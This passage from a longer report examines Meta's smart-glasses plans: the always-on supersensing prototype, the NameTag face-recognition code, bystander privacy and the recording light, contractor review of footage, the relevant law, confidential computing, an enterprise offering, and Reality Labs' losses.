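SSG, the supersensing prototype in Himel's memo, would keep its cameras and sensors on for hours so that the assistant could follow the wearer's day. It would affect people who never buy a Meta device more than any other part of the plan would, because it would also collect the faces and voices of people around the wearer.

### How supersensing would work

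The idea is at least a year older than the memo. In 2025 The Information reported that Meta was testing an early version that might remind wearers to take their keys, according to Biometric Update's *Meta trims smart glasses privacy policy ahead of possible FRT integration*. The Financial Times gave the fullest description of the hardware in July 2026, about six weeks after the memo leaked. Its sources described glasses that collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, according to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that the assistant could then summarise the day or repeat something someone had told the wearer earlier.

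Meta would not store the raw footage and sound, and the wearer would have no access to them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reports. The assistant must therefore keep something made from the recordings, or it would have nothing to recall. Meta hasn't explained what that would be. One plausible design keeps short written notes, and for forgotten keys it might work like this:

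1. At 7:40 a photo shows the keys on the kitchen counter.
2. An AI model turns the photo into a note, "keys on kitchen counter, 7:40", and the system deletes the photo.
3. At 8:14 new photos show a coat, a bag and the front door, and the microphones pick up "see you tonight".
4. The model compares this with notes from earlier weeks and concludes that the wearer is leaving for work.
5. It looks up the latest note about the keys and finds no later one of the wearer holding them.
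6. The wearer hears a reminder.

Picking up keys takes about a second, so it can easily happen between two photos, and the wearer would be reminded about keys already in their pocket. More frequent photos would help, but TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* suggests that Meta spaces them out to save battery. Even one photo every five seconds adds up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day.

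The next table compares supersensing with the ways Meta's glasses already capture pictures. The entries on the light in the middle two rows come from MIXED's 2025 article *Meta reportedly planning to add facial recognition to Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*.

| Use of the camera | What starts it | What the glasses capture | Recording light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or video for the gallery | A button or a spoken command | One photo or video | On |
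| Question about something in view | "Hey Meta" and a question | One photo | On |
| Live AI | A spoken command | Video and sound for one session | On |
| Supersensing (prototype) | Probably a setting, off by default | Sound all the time, a photo every few seconds | Off, under the reported plan |

The wearer has to decide to take each photo, and a person nearby has at least a chance to see the light and object to being photographed. But the wearer decides to turn on supersensing only once, perhaps weeks earlier, and may have forgotten about it by the time a friend sits down to talk.

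### The light and the SSG prototype

Meta executives discussed leaving the light off during supersensing, though the plans could still change. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives the reason as "LED fatigue", presumably the idea that people stop noticing a light that is always on. The concern has some merit, since people nearby would learn only that the glasses were switched on if the light shone all day. That is a reason to find a better signal, but the reported plan doesn't include one.

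That same week, Meta (2026) published answers to common questions about its glasses, writing that the light blinks "whenever content is being captured for your gallery". Supersensing glasses could keep their light off without breaking that promise, since none of their photos would go to the gallery. Meta also announced that the camera would stop working if someone tampered with or destroyed the light. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a cynic might see the announcement as a distraction from the reports about the prototype.

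Meta's spokesperson, Dina El-Kassaby, declined to comment on prototypes but pointed to Aria, Meta's research glasses, which she said help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". She may have meant that software can extract the information it needs and discard the picture, as in the keys example.

The memo, as Mann reported it, did little more than name SSG. The Decoder's account adds reminders about keys and dinner ingredients, though The Information had already reported the key reminders in 2025. The Financial Times was very likely writing about SSG too, since Meta is unlikely to have had two unrelated projects with the same unusual name. The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day* adds that Meta was considering using the data to train its models. Meta had not announced any supersensing glasses by early December 2026.

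### How glasses could recognise a face

SSG might also recognise faces, as heise suggested. To get from a picture to a name, software needs three steps:

1. Detection: a model finds each face in the picture and crops it.
2. Template: a neural network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for two photos of the same person and different for photos of two people.
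3. Match: the software compares the new list with every list in a database. If the closest one is similar enough, the wearer gets the name stored with it.

Face recognition produces more wrong matches as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A wearer with 500 acquaintances in the database could pass 1,000 strangers in a day. That makes 500,000 comparisons, or about one wrong name every two days. With 100 million people in the database, a single stranger's face would produce about 100 wrong matches. A product that recognises acquaintances is therefore much easier to build than one that names anyone on the street, and easier to defend.

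Wearers can still identify strangers. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, which ran the faces through a public face-search website and then looked up names and home addresses. Meta supplied only the camera. The students built the system as a warning and didn't release the software.

### NameTag

Meta's own face-recognition system was called NameTag internally. The Information described it as a planned way for wearers to ask Meta's AI assistant for information about people they recognise. A WIRED investigation found code for NameTag in the Meta AI app, the companion app for the glasses, according to a summary published on 4 June, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Meta had added the main parts as early as January. The company said it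 was still only exploring the technology.

The EFF examined the app and confirmed that the code was there. It found that NameTag stored each face as 2,048 numbers. Once switched on, NameTag would convert every new face in view to numbers and compare it with the faces in the wearer's own database. Customers couldn't use it, but the code worked. A researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face to the database by hand, and the glasses detected that face when it came into view.

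*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app would also have kept the faces it failed to recognise on the wearer's phone. This is the most important detail for strangers. Even a system meant only for friends has to make a template of a stranger's face to tell that the person isn't a friend. It could delete the template at once, but NameTag apparently did not.

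Meta removed the code within days, and *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) credited the public outcry. Constantin reports that Meta denied the timing had anything to do with WIRED's article. The denial is hard to believe, because the code had been in the app for five months. The EFF also quoted an internal Meta document that proposed launching face recognition "during a dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things.

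Meta kept working on face recognition after the code was removed. Cox (2026) reported in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that on 13 August the US patent office published a Meta patent for a system that uses face recognition to identify people at an event and make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence of a product. By early December, Meta had neither announced face recognition for its glasses nor ruled it out.

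### What wearers want from the camera

A camera on the face mostly benefits the wearer, and some wearers benefit greatly. The Irish Times (2026) singles out blind and visually impaired people, who can hear a description of their surroundings, but notes that most buyers don't need such help. Someone with a failing memory could gain as much from supersensing, and face recognition would spare many people the embarrassment of forgetting a colleague's name. Meta (2025) argues more generally that glasses are the only kind of device that lets an AI see and hear what the wearer does.

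Wearers also risk their own privacy. They take the glasses into bedrooms, bathrooms and doctors' surgeries, and the glasses capture bank cards and computer screens. Most of Meta's privacy measures are meant to protect wearers. Photos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them, and the wearer can delete them. An expert told Fortune (2026) in August that Meta was "making it safe for the consumer", as opposed to the people nearby.

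### What people nearby want

Bystanders get almost none of the benefits and have no settings to change. They have an interest in knowing when someone is recording them, being able to refuse, and preventing a passing moment from becoming a permanent, searchable record. Supersensing would affect the last of these even if Meta deleted every photo. A note that a neighbour looked drunk on Tuesday morning may do more harm than a blurred picture, because the note is easier to find.

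The interests of wearers and the people around them don't always conflict. A wearer who films a friend's party usually wants the friend to be comfortable. But some people buy the glasses because others don't notice them. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts*, a 2025 study of YouTube videos about such devices, quotes a user who likes "how sneaky they are" and uses them to photograph a fiancée who dislikes being photographed with a phone.

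### Whether bystanders notice the light

Meta's main privacy measure for bystanders is the recording light. Its product page, *Privacy, built in every pair*, calls it "a light you can't miss" and describes tests to make it visible in daylight. Independent research is less favourable. In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), users found the light hard to notice by day, and many bystanders didn't know what it was for because it wasn't the familiar blinking red. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier findings that status lights are often too subtle and that sleek frames hide the camera.

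Wearers have reported the same problem. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research in the field, describes a study in which 15 wearers kept diaries for two weeks. They found that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity made the light hard for others to see or understand, so the wearers had to explain themselves.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 293 people in China as bystanders and 232 as wearers, using six scenes ranging from a street to a gym. The next table shows the main results.

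| Measure | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Average privacy concern, from 1 to 7 | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Consider the light sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Say the light is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Want a sound alert | 71.7% | 58.6% |

Wearers were slightly less satisfied with the light than bystanders, the people it is meant to protect. Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Most would avoid the camera, and between 31% and 39% would ask the wearer to delete it. The two groups disagreed most about the gym, where bystanders wanted to be asked for consent beforehand and to have much more control over sharing than wearers were willing to give.

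Participants responded to imagined scenes, and more than 80% of them had degrees. Fewer than a quarter of those answering as wearers had ever owned or used such glasses. The researchers also showed everyone pictures of the light and explained it before asking any questions. A passer-by gets no such explanation and may not notice the camera, so the survey probably overstates how many people would react in practice.

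Wang and colleagues also found that wearers with more experience of the glasses were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders were highly concerned regardless of how familiar they were with the devices. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, but it gives little evidence that people will get used to being filmed.

Meta has rejected the sound alert that most bystanders wanted. The wearer hears a shutter sound, but Meta says making it audible at a distance isn't practical. That is debatable for single photos, since phones in Japan have made an audible click for years, but Meta is clearly right about supersensing, because people wouldn't tolerate a click every few seconds.

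*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a study in which 150 people judged videos of different recording methods. On some measures of privacy and social fear, they preferred a system that recorded only when triggered by speech over one that recorded continuously.

### Covert filming and the contractors in Kenya

Since the second generation, Meta's glasses have disabled the camera when they detect that something is covering the light. Some wearers began damaging the light instead, and some people sold this as a service. Meta responded with its July update, and the company also removes advertisements for such services and threatens legal action. A later update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through, according to Outlook Business. These measures make secret filming harder, but they don't help people who don't notice a working light or don't understand what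 it means.

The best-documented privacy failure involved Meta's handling of footage. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing pictures and sound from the glasses. They worked for Sama, a contractor that labelled the material to train Meta's AI, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. The workers described seeing bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One thought the people in the videos didn't know about the recording, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording", according to Business Standard (2026).

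That worker was probably right about some of the clips. UploadVR points out that the glasses can mishear ordinary speech as "Hey Meta" and take a picture. This became more likely when Meta dropped the "look and" requirement. A wearer might therefore send an intimate photo to Meta without deciding to take one.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the articles appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers* reports that Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta for an explanation. Meta still says it may review what people share with Meta AI, after filtering it to remove identifying details. Some of the workers in Kenya said they could see faces despite the filter.

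In March, buyers sued Meta in a federal court in California, arguing that it had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to contractors. On 31 August, their lawyers extended the case to people who had never owned the glasses but appeared in the footage. The lawyers argue that even a bystander who sees the glasses and agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to have the footage stored and inspected by workers overseas, according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). Meta disputes the allegations and says many other companies review data in the same way. The court had not ruled on the claims when Hong wrote.

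That argument is stronger than it may look because bystanders have no contract with Meta, whereas wearers have at least accepted its terms, whether or not they read them. Bystanders also can't tell from a blinking light that a stranger in another country may watch the video.

### The law on recordings, faces and personal data

American law is stricter about sound than about pictures. People can generally photograph others in public places, although laws against voyeurism protect changing rooms and similar spaces. To record a private conversation, federal law and most states require the consent of one participant, who can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. California's law covers electronic eavesdropping as well as recording, so a company would probably still be liable if it deleted the sound afterwards. People can sue under that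 law for at least $5,000 per violation.

In UC Today's *Meta's Always-On AI Glasses Could Be Heading Into Your Next Meeting*, McCreary said that taking photos every few seconds without a clear signal "runs headlong into the law". Capturing sound continuously is probably a greater legal risk than taking the photos.

A few states have separate laws on face templates. The strictest is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires written consent before anyone collects a scan of a person's face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The EFF notes that Meta paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over face recognition in Facebook photos. A feature like NameTag would be very hard to offer lawfully in Illinois because nobody can get written consent from every passer-by.

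Meta might argue that it collects nothing if the templates stay on the wearer's phone. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument from Apple about unlocking phones with a face or fingerprint. But that case involved customers who had scanned themselves, whereas NameTag would have scanned other people. The law also applies to individuals, so keeping the templates on the phone could shift some of the legal risk from Meta to its customers.

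The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead requires anyone who handles information about an identifiable person, including a picture or a voice, to have a legal basis for doing so and normally to inform the person. Health information and biometric templates used to identify someone have extra protection, and companies often need explicit consent to use either. Purely personal or household activities are exempt, but in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that this exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. European privacy regulators have criticised the small size of the light on Meta's glasses, according to Carleton University.

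### One conversation in New York and in Germany

Suppose Maya wears supersensing glasses, with their light off, to visit her friend Tom. Tom mentions that his sister is seriously ill. The glasses pick up his words, and the assistant keeps a note to remind Maya to ask about the sister next week.

New York's eavesdropping law allows this because Maya is part of the conversation and her own consent is enough. Tom has no right under that law to know about the recording, and his sister has no say because she wasn't there. That would change if Maya deliberately left the glasses on the table while she went out and Tom phoned his sister, since nobody in that conversation would have agreed to a recording.

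In Germany, recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A court would have to decide whether glasses that hold the sound for a few seconds and keep only a note have "recorded" it. Maya may be able to rely on the household exemption for her own use of the note, but Meta can't. It would need a legal basis for processing Tom's voice and a stronger one for the sister's illness, and the sister can't consent to processing she has never heard of.

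The missing light would be a problem in itself, because Germany bans devices that look like everyday objects and are made for secret recording. In 2017 its telecoms regulator used that ban against Cayla, a talking doll with a concealed microphone. Glasses with a visible signal are much easier to defend under such a law. Meta offered Live AI first in the United States and Canada, and it would have good reasons to do the same with supersensing.

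### What Private Processing protects

Besides Private Processing for its glasses, Meta is working on an optional confidential virtual machine for the Muse agent. Both would use confidential computing, a way to process data on a server without letting the server's owner read it.

Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but the computer that runs the AI model has to read the message to answer it, as *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* explains. Confidential computing runs the model in a sealed virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory, so neither the rest of the server nor Meta's staff can read its contents.

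Meta (2025) described the system when it introduced Private Processing for WhatsApp. Applied to a photo from the glasses, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine app without identifying the user.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. The server sends proof of exactly which software is running in the sealed machine. The phone checks this against a public log kept by a third party, and it sends nothing if the two don't match.
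4. The phone encrypts the photo with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed machine can use.
5. The model answers, and the machine deletes the photo when the session ends.

This would stop a curious employee, a hacker who had broken into Meta's ordinary systems, and a contractor in Nairobi. It would have prevented the review of any picture that went through it. Meta already has experience with the technology. One of its engineers, Hui (2026), gave a talk in June on lessons from running confidential virtual machines at WhatsApp's scale.

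The protection isn't complete. Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of secure hardware and that someone with physical access to a server might defeat it. Error logs could leak data, so Meta filters them. Prompt injection also remains possible.

Supersensing would also fit poorly with Private Processing, which keeps nothing after each session, because an assistant that finds lost keys needs notes from the whole day. Those notes would have to stay on the phone or in storage that only the wearer's devices could unlock. Meta also could not train its models on photos it cannot read, so it would have to choose between this protection and the training it was reportedly considering. Techsponential's analyst recommends that Meta process pictures for its assistant without letting people view them or using them for training, and says that Apple takes this approach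 with new summary tools on its watch.

The Muse agent makes privacy even harder to protect, because the agent has to keep files and send information to other people. A confidential virtual machine could keep Meta's staff from accessing a user's files, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a file to the wrong person.

### Why this doesn't settle a bystander's objection

Private Processing would protect the wearer's data from Meta, but Tom's complaint is about Maya, who would still have a searchable note about his sister. He also can't check whether the glasses use Private Processing or whether it works, because the server sends its proof to Maya's phone.

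It could even make Tom's rights under European law harder to use. He can ask a company for the data it holds about him and, in many cases, have it deleted. But if only Maya's devices can unlock the notes, Meta can't search them for his name, and he would have to rely on her goodwill. Face recognition on the phone creates the same problem, because Meta's servers might never receive the template.

Bystanders have to be protected at the camera, before there is any footage to encrypt. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes one attempt, a system called BystandARIA. A bystander carries a small light that flashes a coded message, and software processing the glasses' video reads the code and turns face blurring on or off for that person. In controlled tests it detected the signals with 85% accuracy, but lighting, distance and movement affected the results. It also puts the burden on the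 wrong person, because bystanders would have to carry a device to avoid being filmed by someone else's glasses.

Wang and colleagues suggest that glasses should instead adapt to the place, with automatic protection in sensitive settings such as gyms and hospitals. Meta could build that without bystanders' help, although the glasses would need to detect their location. Meta's camera-free glasses are simpler and already on sale. They remove the objection to pictures, but they still have microphones, and Tom's objection is mostly about what he said that morning.

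## Wearables for Work

Himel also planned to sell wearables to companies under the name Wearables for Work. He reportedly aimed to sign up at least 10 companies and to deploy devices at two or more large organisations that need 100 each. Engadget describes the offering as a subscription service, but no price has become public.

The Next Web compared the service to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that companies add to their office software for a monthly fee. It guessed at features such as meeting transcripts, which would suit people who work at desks. But Himel reportedly wrote about functions built for a single industry, which sound more suited to warehouses or repair crews.

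### What a trial of 200 devices is for

Two deployments of 100 devices each would total 200, or 0.002% of the 10 million wearables Himel wanted Meta to sell in the second half of 2026. If all 10 companies took 100 each, the share would be 0.01%. At $299 a pair, the price of Meta Glasses at their June launch, 200 pairs would bring in about $60,000.

Meta and the customer can learn from a trial of this size. A hundred technicians doing four jobs a day each complete 8,000 jobs in 20 working days, or about a month. If half of them wear the glasses, their employer can compare how long the two groups take over repairs and how often they have to return to redo a job. It can also see how many people still wear the glasses in the third month, after the novelty has worn off. The trial would be too small to show whether the glasses prevent or cause rare accidents, such as falls from ladders.

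A pilot with 100 devices would also test device administration. One manager can set up five pairs by hand, but with 100 in use, people will regularly lose a pair, forget a passcode or leave the company. Smaller pilots at ten companies in several industries could instead help Meta decide which industry to build software for first.

### What a company needs from the glasses

A consumer buys a pair of glasses, links them to a personal account and decides what to record, but in a company different people buy the glasses, wear them and take responsibility for the data.

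Meta had already dealt with much of this for its virtual reality headsets. UploadVR's *Meta Is Shutting Down Its Quest For Business Program* (2026) describes a service with a commercial licence and warranty, priority support and device management, which lets a company control all its headsets from one place, for example to install an app on each one or lock one that is lost. Customers could do this with Meta's own software or with systems they already had, such as Microsoft Intune.

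The service had two subscriptions. Individual Mode, at $15 a month per headset, tied a device to one employee with a Meta account. Shared Mode cost $24 and showed only the apps an administrator had chosen, so day and night shifts could use the same headsets. At the Shared Mode price, 200 pairs of glasses would earn Meta $57,600 a year.

Less than two weeks after the memo leaked, an outside company offered part of this for Meta's glasses. ArborXR (2026), which sells device management for headsets, announced that a support expert could now watch the view from a worker's Meta glasses in a web browser and talk to the worker through the glasses. *Discover a Better Way to Monitor Meta AI Glasses* lists the setup steps. The employer enrols an Android phone in ArborXR's system, pairs the glasses with the phone through the ordinary Meta AI app, and turns on developer mode, a setting for people who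 build apps.

The company therefore manages the phone, and the glasses are an accessory to it. That is good enough for a small pilot, but 100 pairs of glasses require 100 managed phones, all relying on a setting that Meta didn't design for everyday business use.

Google and Samsung start with an advantage in the workplace. In *Gemini Smart Glasses Preorders Open at $395*, Blake (2026) reports that their glasses, which ship on 10 December, work with the systems companies already use to manage Android devices. Blake adds that companies still need their own rules about what employees may record, where the data is stored and who can open it.

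Those rules are hard to enforce on consumer glasses. When an employee asks Meta AI about something in view, Meta may review the picture. A hospital could not accept that for a picture of a patient. It would need a contract that forbids Meta from reviewing such pictures or training on them, and that sets a date for deleting them. Many customers might value such a contract more than any new feature.

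The assistant also needs information about the specific job. Muse Spark may recognise a type of pump, but it has no access to the service history of the pump in front of the wearer unless someone connects it to the company's records. The most likely way to do that is through Meta's Device Access Toolkit, which lets outside developers connect their apps to the glasses.

### A repair with remote guidance

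A technician called Lena is on a ladder in a supermarket's plant room, where a refrigeration unit has failed. She knows the common faults but has never worked on this model. The company's specialist is 200 kilometres away.

With a phone, Lena can describe what she sees or hold up the camera, but that leaves her only one hand for the repair. With glasses, she starts a call and the specialist sees the open unit from her point of view. The specialist tells her which relay to test, watches her test it and hears the result. She replaces the part, so nobody has to come back the next day.

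If Lena needs the specialist on one job in ten, and each call avoids a two-hour second visit, the glasses save an average of 12 minutes per job. They save almost nothing on the other nine jobs, so her depot might do better with a few shared pairs than with one for every technician. It would then need something like Shared Mode.

The farm equipment maker AGCO used Google Glass to cut production time for some equipment by up to 25%, according to PhoneArena's *Google stops sales of Google Glass to businesses* (2023). That figure is a best case from a factory, where people can plan the instructions in advance, while a repair technician often doesn't know what the job is until they open the equipment.

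The call could also fail in several ways:

- Plant rooms and basements often have poor reception, and without a connection the specialist sees nothing.
- Streaming video drains the battery, so a long call would probably run into the same limit of an hour or two as live AI. TechWorld BD's *Meta Ray-Ban display glasses target the workplace* warns that even the Display needs recharging in its case during a frontline shift.
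- The camera follows Lena's head, not her eyes. She can glance sideways at a label behind a pipe, but the specialist can't see it until she turns.
- Without a display in the glasses, the specialist can't circle the right screw. "The one on the left" is a poor instruction when there are four.
- The compressor next to her may drown out the small speakers.

A phone with a marked-up photo is better than the glasses for the screw. Lena could ask the AI assistant instead of the specialist, which would also save the specialist's time. But a confident wrong answer about which wire is live could injure her, so a company should automate this part of the job last.

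### How earlier business devices ended

Three large companies, including Meta, have already sold headsets or glasses to businesses and then stopped.

| Product | Price | End of sales or production | End of support | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass Enterprise Edition 2 | $999 | March 2023 | September 2023 | None |
| Microsoft HoloLens 2 | $3,500 | By October 2024 | December 2027 | None |
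| Meta's Quest business service | Headset plus $15 or $24 a month | February 2026 | January 2030 | Focus on consumer products |

Google turned to businesses after the public rejected the first version of Glass, partly over privacy. McGraw Hill's *Google Says Goodbye to Google Glass* (2023) mentions factory workers who could look up manuals while working on a machine, and medical staff who could check patient records during an appointment. When Google ended sales, it gave customers six more months of support. The glasses kept working after that, but Google warned in its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023) that the built-in video calling app, the most important app for companies that had bought Glass for remote guidance, might stop working at any time.

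Microsoft gave no reason for discontinuing HoloLens in the part of its statement quoted by Pure Xbox's *Microsoft Exits Headset Market With Discontinuation Of HoloLens* (2024), but price and weight are plausible ones. HoloLens 2 weighed 566 grams, more than ten times as much as a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Ergonomic and reliability problems also delayed a version for the US Army for years. Foley (2024) reported in *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027* that Microsoft planned to continue in mixed reality partly through other companies' devices, such as Meta's Quest headsets.

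Sixteen months later, Meta stopped selling those headsets to businesses. Meta (2026) said it wanted to focus on consumer hardware and software for virtual reality. The announcement came the same week Meta laid off more than 1,000 people at Reality Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to stop selling Quest headsets to businesses, discontinue multiple VR features* (2026), so cutting costs was very likely part of the reason. Meta also closed Horizon Workrooms, its app for meetings in virtual reality. Constellation Research's *Meta cuts Horizon Workrooms* attributes the closure to a lack of demand for such meetings and notes that Meta had dropped another workplace product, Workplace, in 2024.

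The memo leaked only 14 weeks after the headset sales ended, so a cautious buyer would ask how long Wearables for Work would last. Meta treated its headset customers better than Google had treated its own, though, giving them free licences and almost four more years of support.

AI glasses also have a commercial advantage over Glass Enterprise and HoloLens, which depended on business customers. Millions of consumers already pay for the development of Meta's glasses, so a business version mostly needs software and support. But Meta could easily cancel a business version that was only a sideline, and it said it dropped the headset service because it preferred to prioritize consumers.

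### What Meta has offered businesses since May

Wearables for Work had no publicly known launch or customers by early December 2026. Companies often test new equipment without announcing it, so Meta may be running private pilots, and it is impossible to tell whether Himel has reached his goal of 10 companies.

Meta's *AI glasses for work* page promotes its consumer glasses to workers for calls, translation and reminders, all through the usual "Hey Meta" command. Employees can use these functions without their employer's help, but the page offers an IT department little beyond what it could get from a shop.

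The best evidence of wearables in actual jobs comes from a grant programme that Meta opened in January, before the memo. In July, Meta (2026) named 30 recipients from nearly 500 applicants. Proformance-AI is building an app that guides roadside mechanics through a diagnosis. Onsite is connecting its software for contractors to the glasses so that contractors can dictate notes and estimates while they work. The Mycelia Foundation gives glasses to rural broadband installers so they can get safety guidance at heights where they can't hold a phone.

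These organisations aren't customers in the memo's sense, because Meta is paying them. *Half of Meta's $1.9 Million Glasses Grant Fund* (Castillo, 2026) puts the total at $1,875,000. Twenty-five organisations that already used the glasses shared $875,000, which leaves $1 million for five app developers. In the terms in *AI Glasses Impact Grants*, Meta asks those developers for "a clear idea for a consumer app", so the programme wasn't designed mainly to find business software. Even so, an app like Onsite's is close to what Himel seems to have had in mind.

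On 28 September Meta started a division called Meta Enterprise Platform, which it presented as a way to help businesses use AI to grow (Meta, 2026). Its head, CJ Desai, came from the database company MongoDB and reports to Zuckerberg. *Next major pillar* (Dina, 2026) lists the first products as the Muse agent, an agent for businesses, a programming interface and a coding tool. Glasses aren't on the list, but the division could still help Himel, since it gives Meta a sales force for business customers, and a customer that adopts Muse may later want it on glasses.

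In October, Meta (2026) announced a pilot with EssilorLuxottica and the Pinacoteca di Brera, a museum in Milan, to widen access to art with AI glasses. Meta didn't present the pilot as part of Wearables for Work.

Snap has been more open about its plans. In September it brought Nvidia, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division into an effort to sell its $2,195 augmented reality glasses to businesses (Udinmwen, 2026, *Snap brings Nvidia, Salesforce, and AWS into its AR glasses push*). The glasses cost more than seven times as much as the $299 Meta Glasses, but they can place instructions in the wearer's view, which would solve Lena's problem with the screws.

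There is some reason to doubt claims that businesses already use smart glasses widely. UC Today's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Glasses Start Rollout* attributed the market's rapid growth in 2025 to pilots in fields such as logistics and healthcare. Pilots usually involve dozens or hundreds of devices, far too few to explain sales in the millions. *Are AI Glasses Really the Future of Work?* (Walker, 2026) is more sceptical and places the glasses in a series of inventions, from the laptop to the metaverse, that were supposed to free people from their desks.

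### When the employer owns the glasses

Employees may not be able to refuse glasses issued by their employer, unlike people who choose to wear Meta's consumer glasses. The camera that lets a specialist see a broken relay can also let a manager see how long the technician spent on a coffee break.

Consent is a weak protection here because employees who refuse could lose their jobs. For this reason, European data protection regulators have long argued that employees can rarely consent freely. An employer in the EU therefore usually needs another legal basis and has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, also has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. American employers generally have more freedom. New York, for instance, requires them to give new employees written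 notice if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use, but doesn't require them to justify the monitoring.

Laws on recording conversations still apply, so a manager who secretly switched on the microphones while two technicians were talking could break the law even in a state that requires only one person's consent. In ArborXR's system, the expert can start a session from the company's portal. An employer should require the worker to accept each session before the camera comes on and give the worker an easy way to end it.

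The harder problem arises when the company records footage for a good reason and later uses it for something else. A video of Lena's repair could train new staff, and it could protect her if the supermarket accused her of breaking the unit. It could also be used as evidence that she works more slowly than her colleagues. A policy can limit this by requiring the company to state the purpose in advance, delete routine footage after a few weeks and keep it out of performance reviews. Employees will have more reason to trust the policy if they can see a log of who has watched their videos.

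Customers and colleagues need protection too. Lena should tell the supermarket before she starts streaming from its plant room, and a technician in someone's home should ask first. Colleagues can learn about the cameras from a sign at the depot, but a customer who has never been there won't see it.

A worker who needs prescription lenses can't take off the company's glasses during a private conversation unless they have brought another pair. The employer could pay for an ordinary pair as well, or choose glasses with a camera that the worker can cover.

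Many employers will face these questions before they buy any glasses. City AM's *What happens if workers start wearing Meta glasses to the office?* argues that most medium and large organisations almost certainly have a few employees who already wear their own, and that many lack a clear policy on what those employees may record. An employer can't control the settings of a device it doesn't own. It can restrict where people wear the glasses, but anyone with prescription lenses will need time to get another pair.

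## Sales targets, subscriptions and Reality Labs' losses

Selling a few hundred pairs of glasses to business customers would make no visible difference to Reality Labs' finances. The division lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion, as Meta (2026) reported in January. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $4.03 billion on revenue of $402 million, according to Abraham's Reuters story about the memo. It therefore spent about $4.43 billion in those three months, or about $11 for every dollar of revenue.

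The table adds the next two quarters. The second-quarter figures come from the results Meta (2026) published in July, and the third-quarter figures from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), an account of Meta's earnings call on 21 October.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.15 billion | $17.7 billion | $9.30 |
| 2025 | $2.21 billion | $19.2 billion | $9.70 |
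| First quarter of 2026 | $402 million | $4.03 billion | $11.00 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $431 million | $4.62 billion | $11.70 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $443 million | $4.13 billion | $10.30 |

The quarterly results look worse than the full-year results partly because they exclude the Christmas season. Reality Labs' revenue was $955 million in the last quarter of 2025, or 43% of its total for the year.

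Reality Labs' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 6% lower than a year earlier. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, attributed the fall to weaker sales of Quest headsets, which growth in glasses only partly offset. The comparison is a little unfair because shops stocked up on Quest headsets for the holidays in the third quarter of 2025, according to UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs revenue up as retailers stock Quest 3S*. Over the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose by 2% and the loss shrank by 3%.

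Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. MarketBeat, a site for investors, points out that the loss has grown every year since Meta began reporting it, from $4.5 billion in 2019. A loss within the 2026 forecast would therefore be the first annual decrease.

Meta publishes a single set of figures for all of Reality Labs, including headsets and glasses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss comes from the glasses or whether Meta makes money on a typical pair.

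### The target of 10 million devices

Himel wanted Meta to sell 10 million wearables in the second half of 2026. EssilorLuxottica had sold just over 7 million pairs of glasses with Meta in all of 2025, so the target was nearly three times the previous year's rate. The second half of 2025 is a fairer comparison, because people buy a large share of their gadgets before Christmas.

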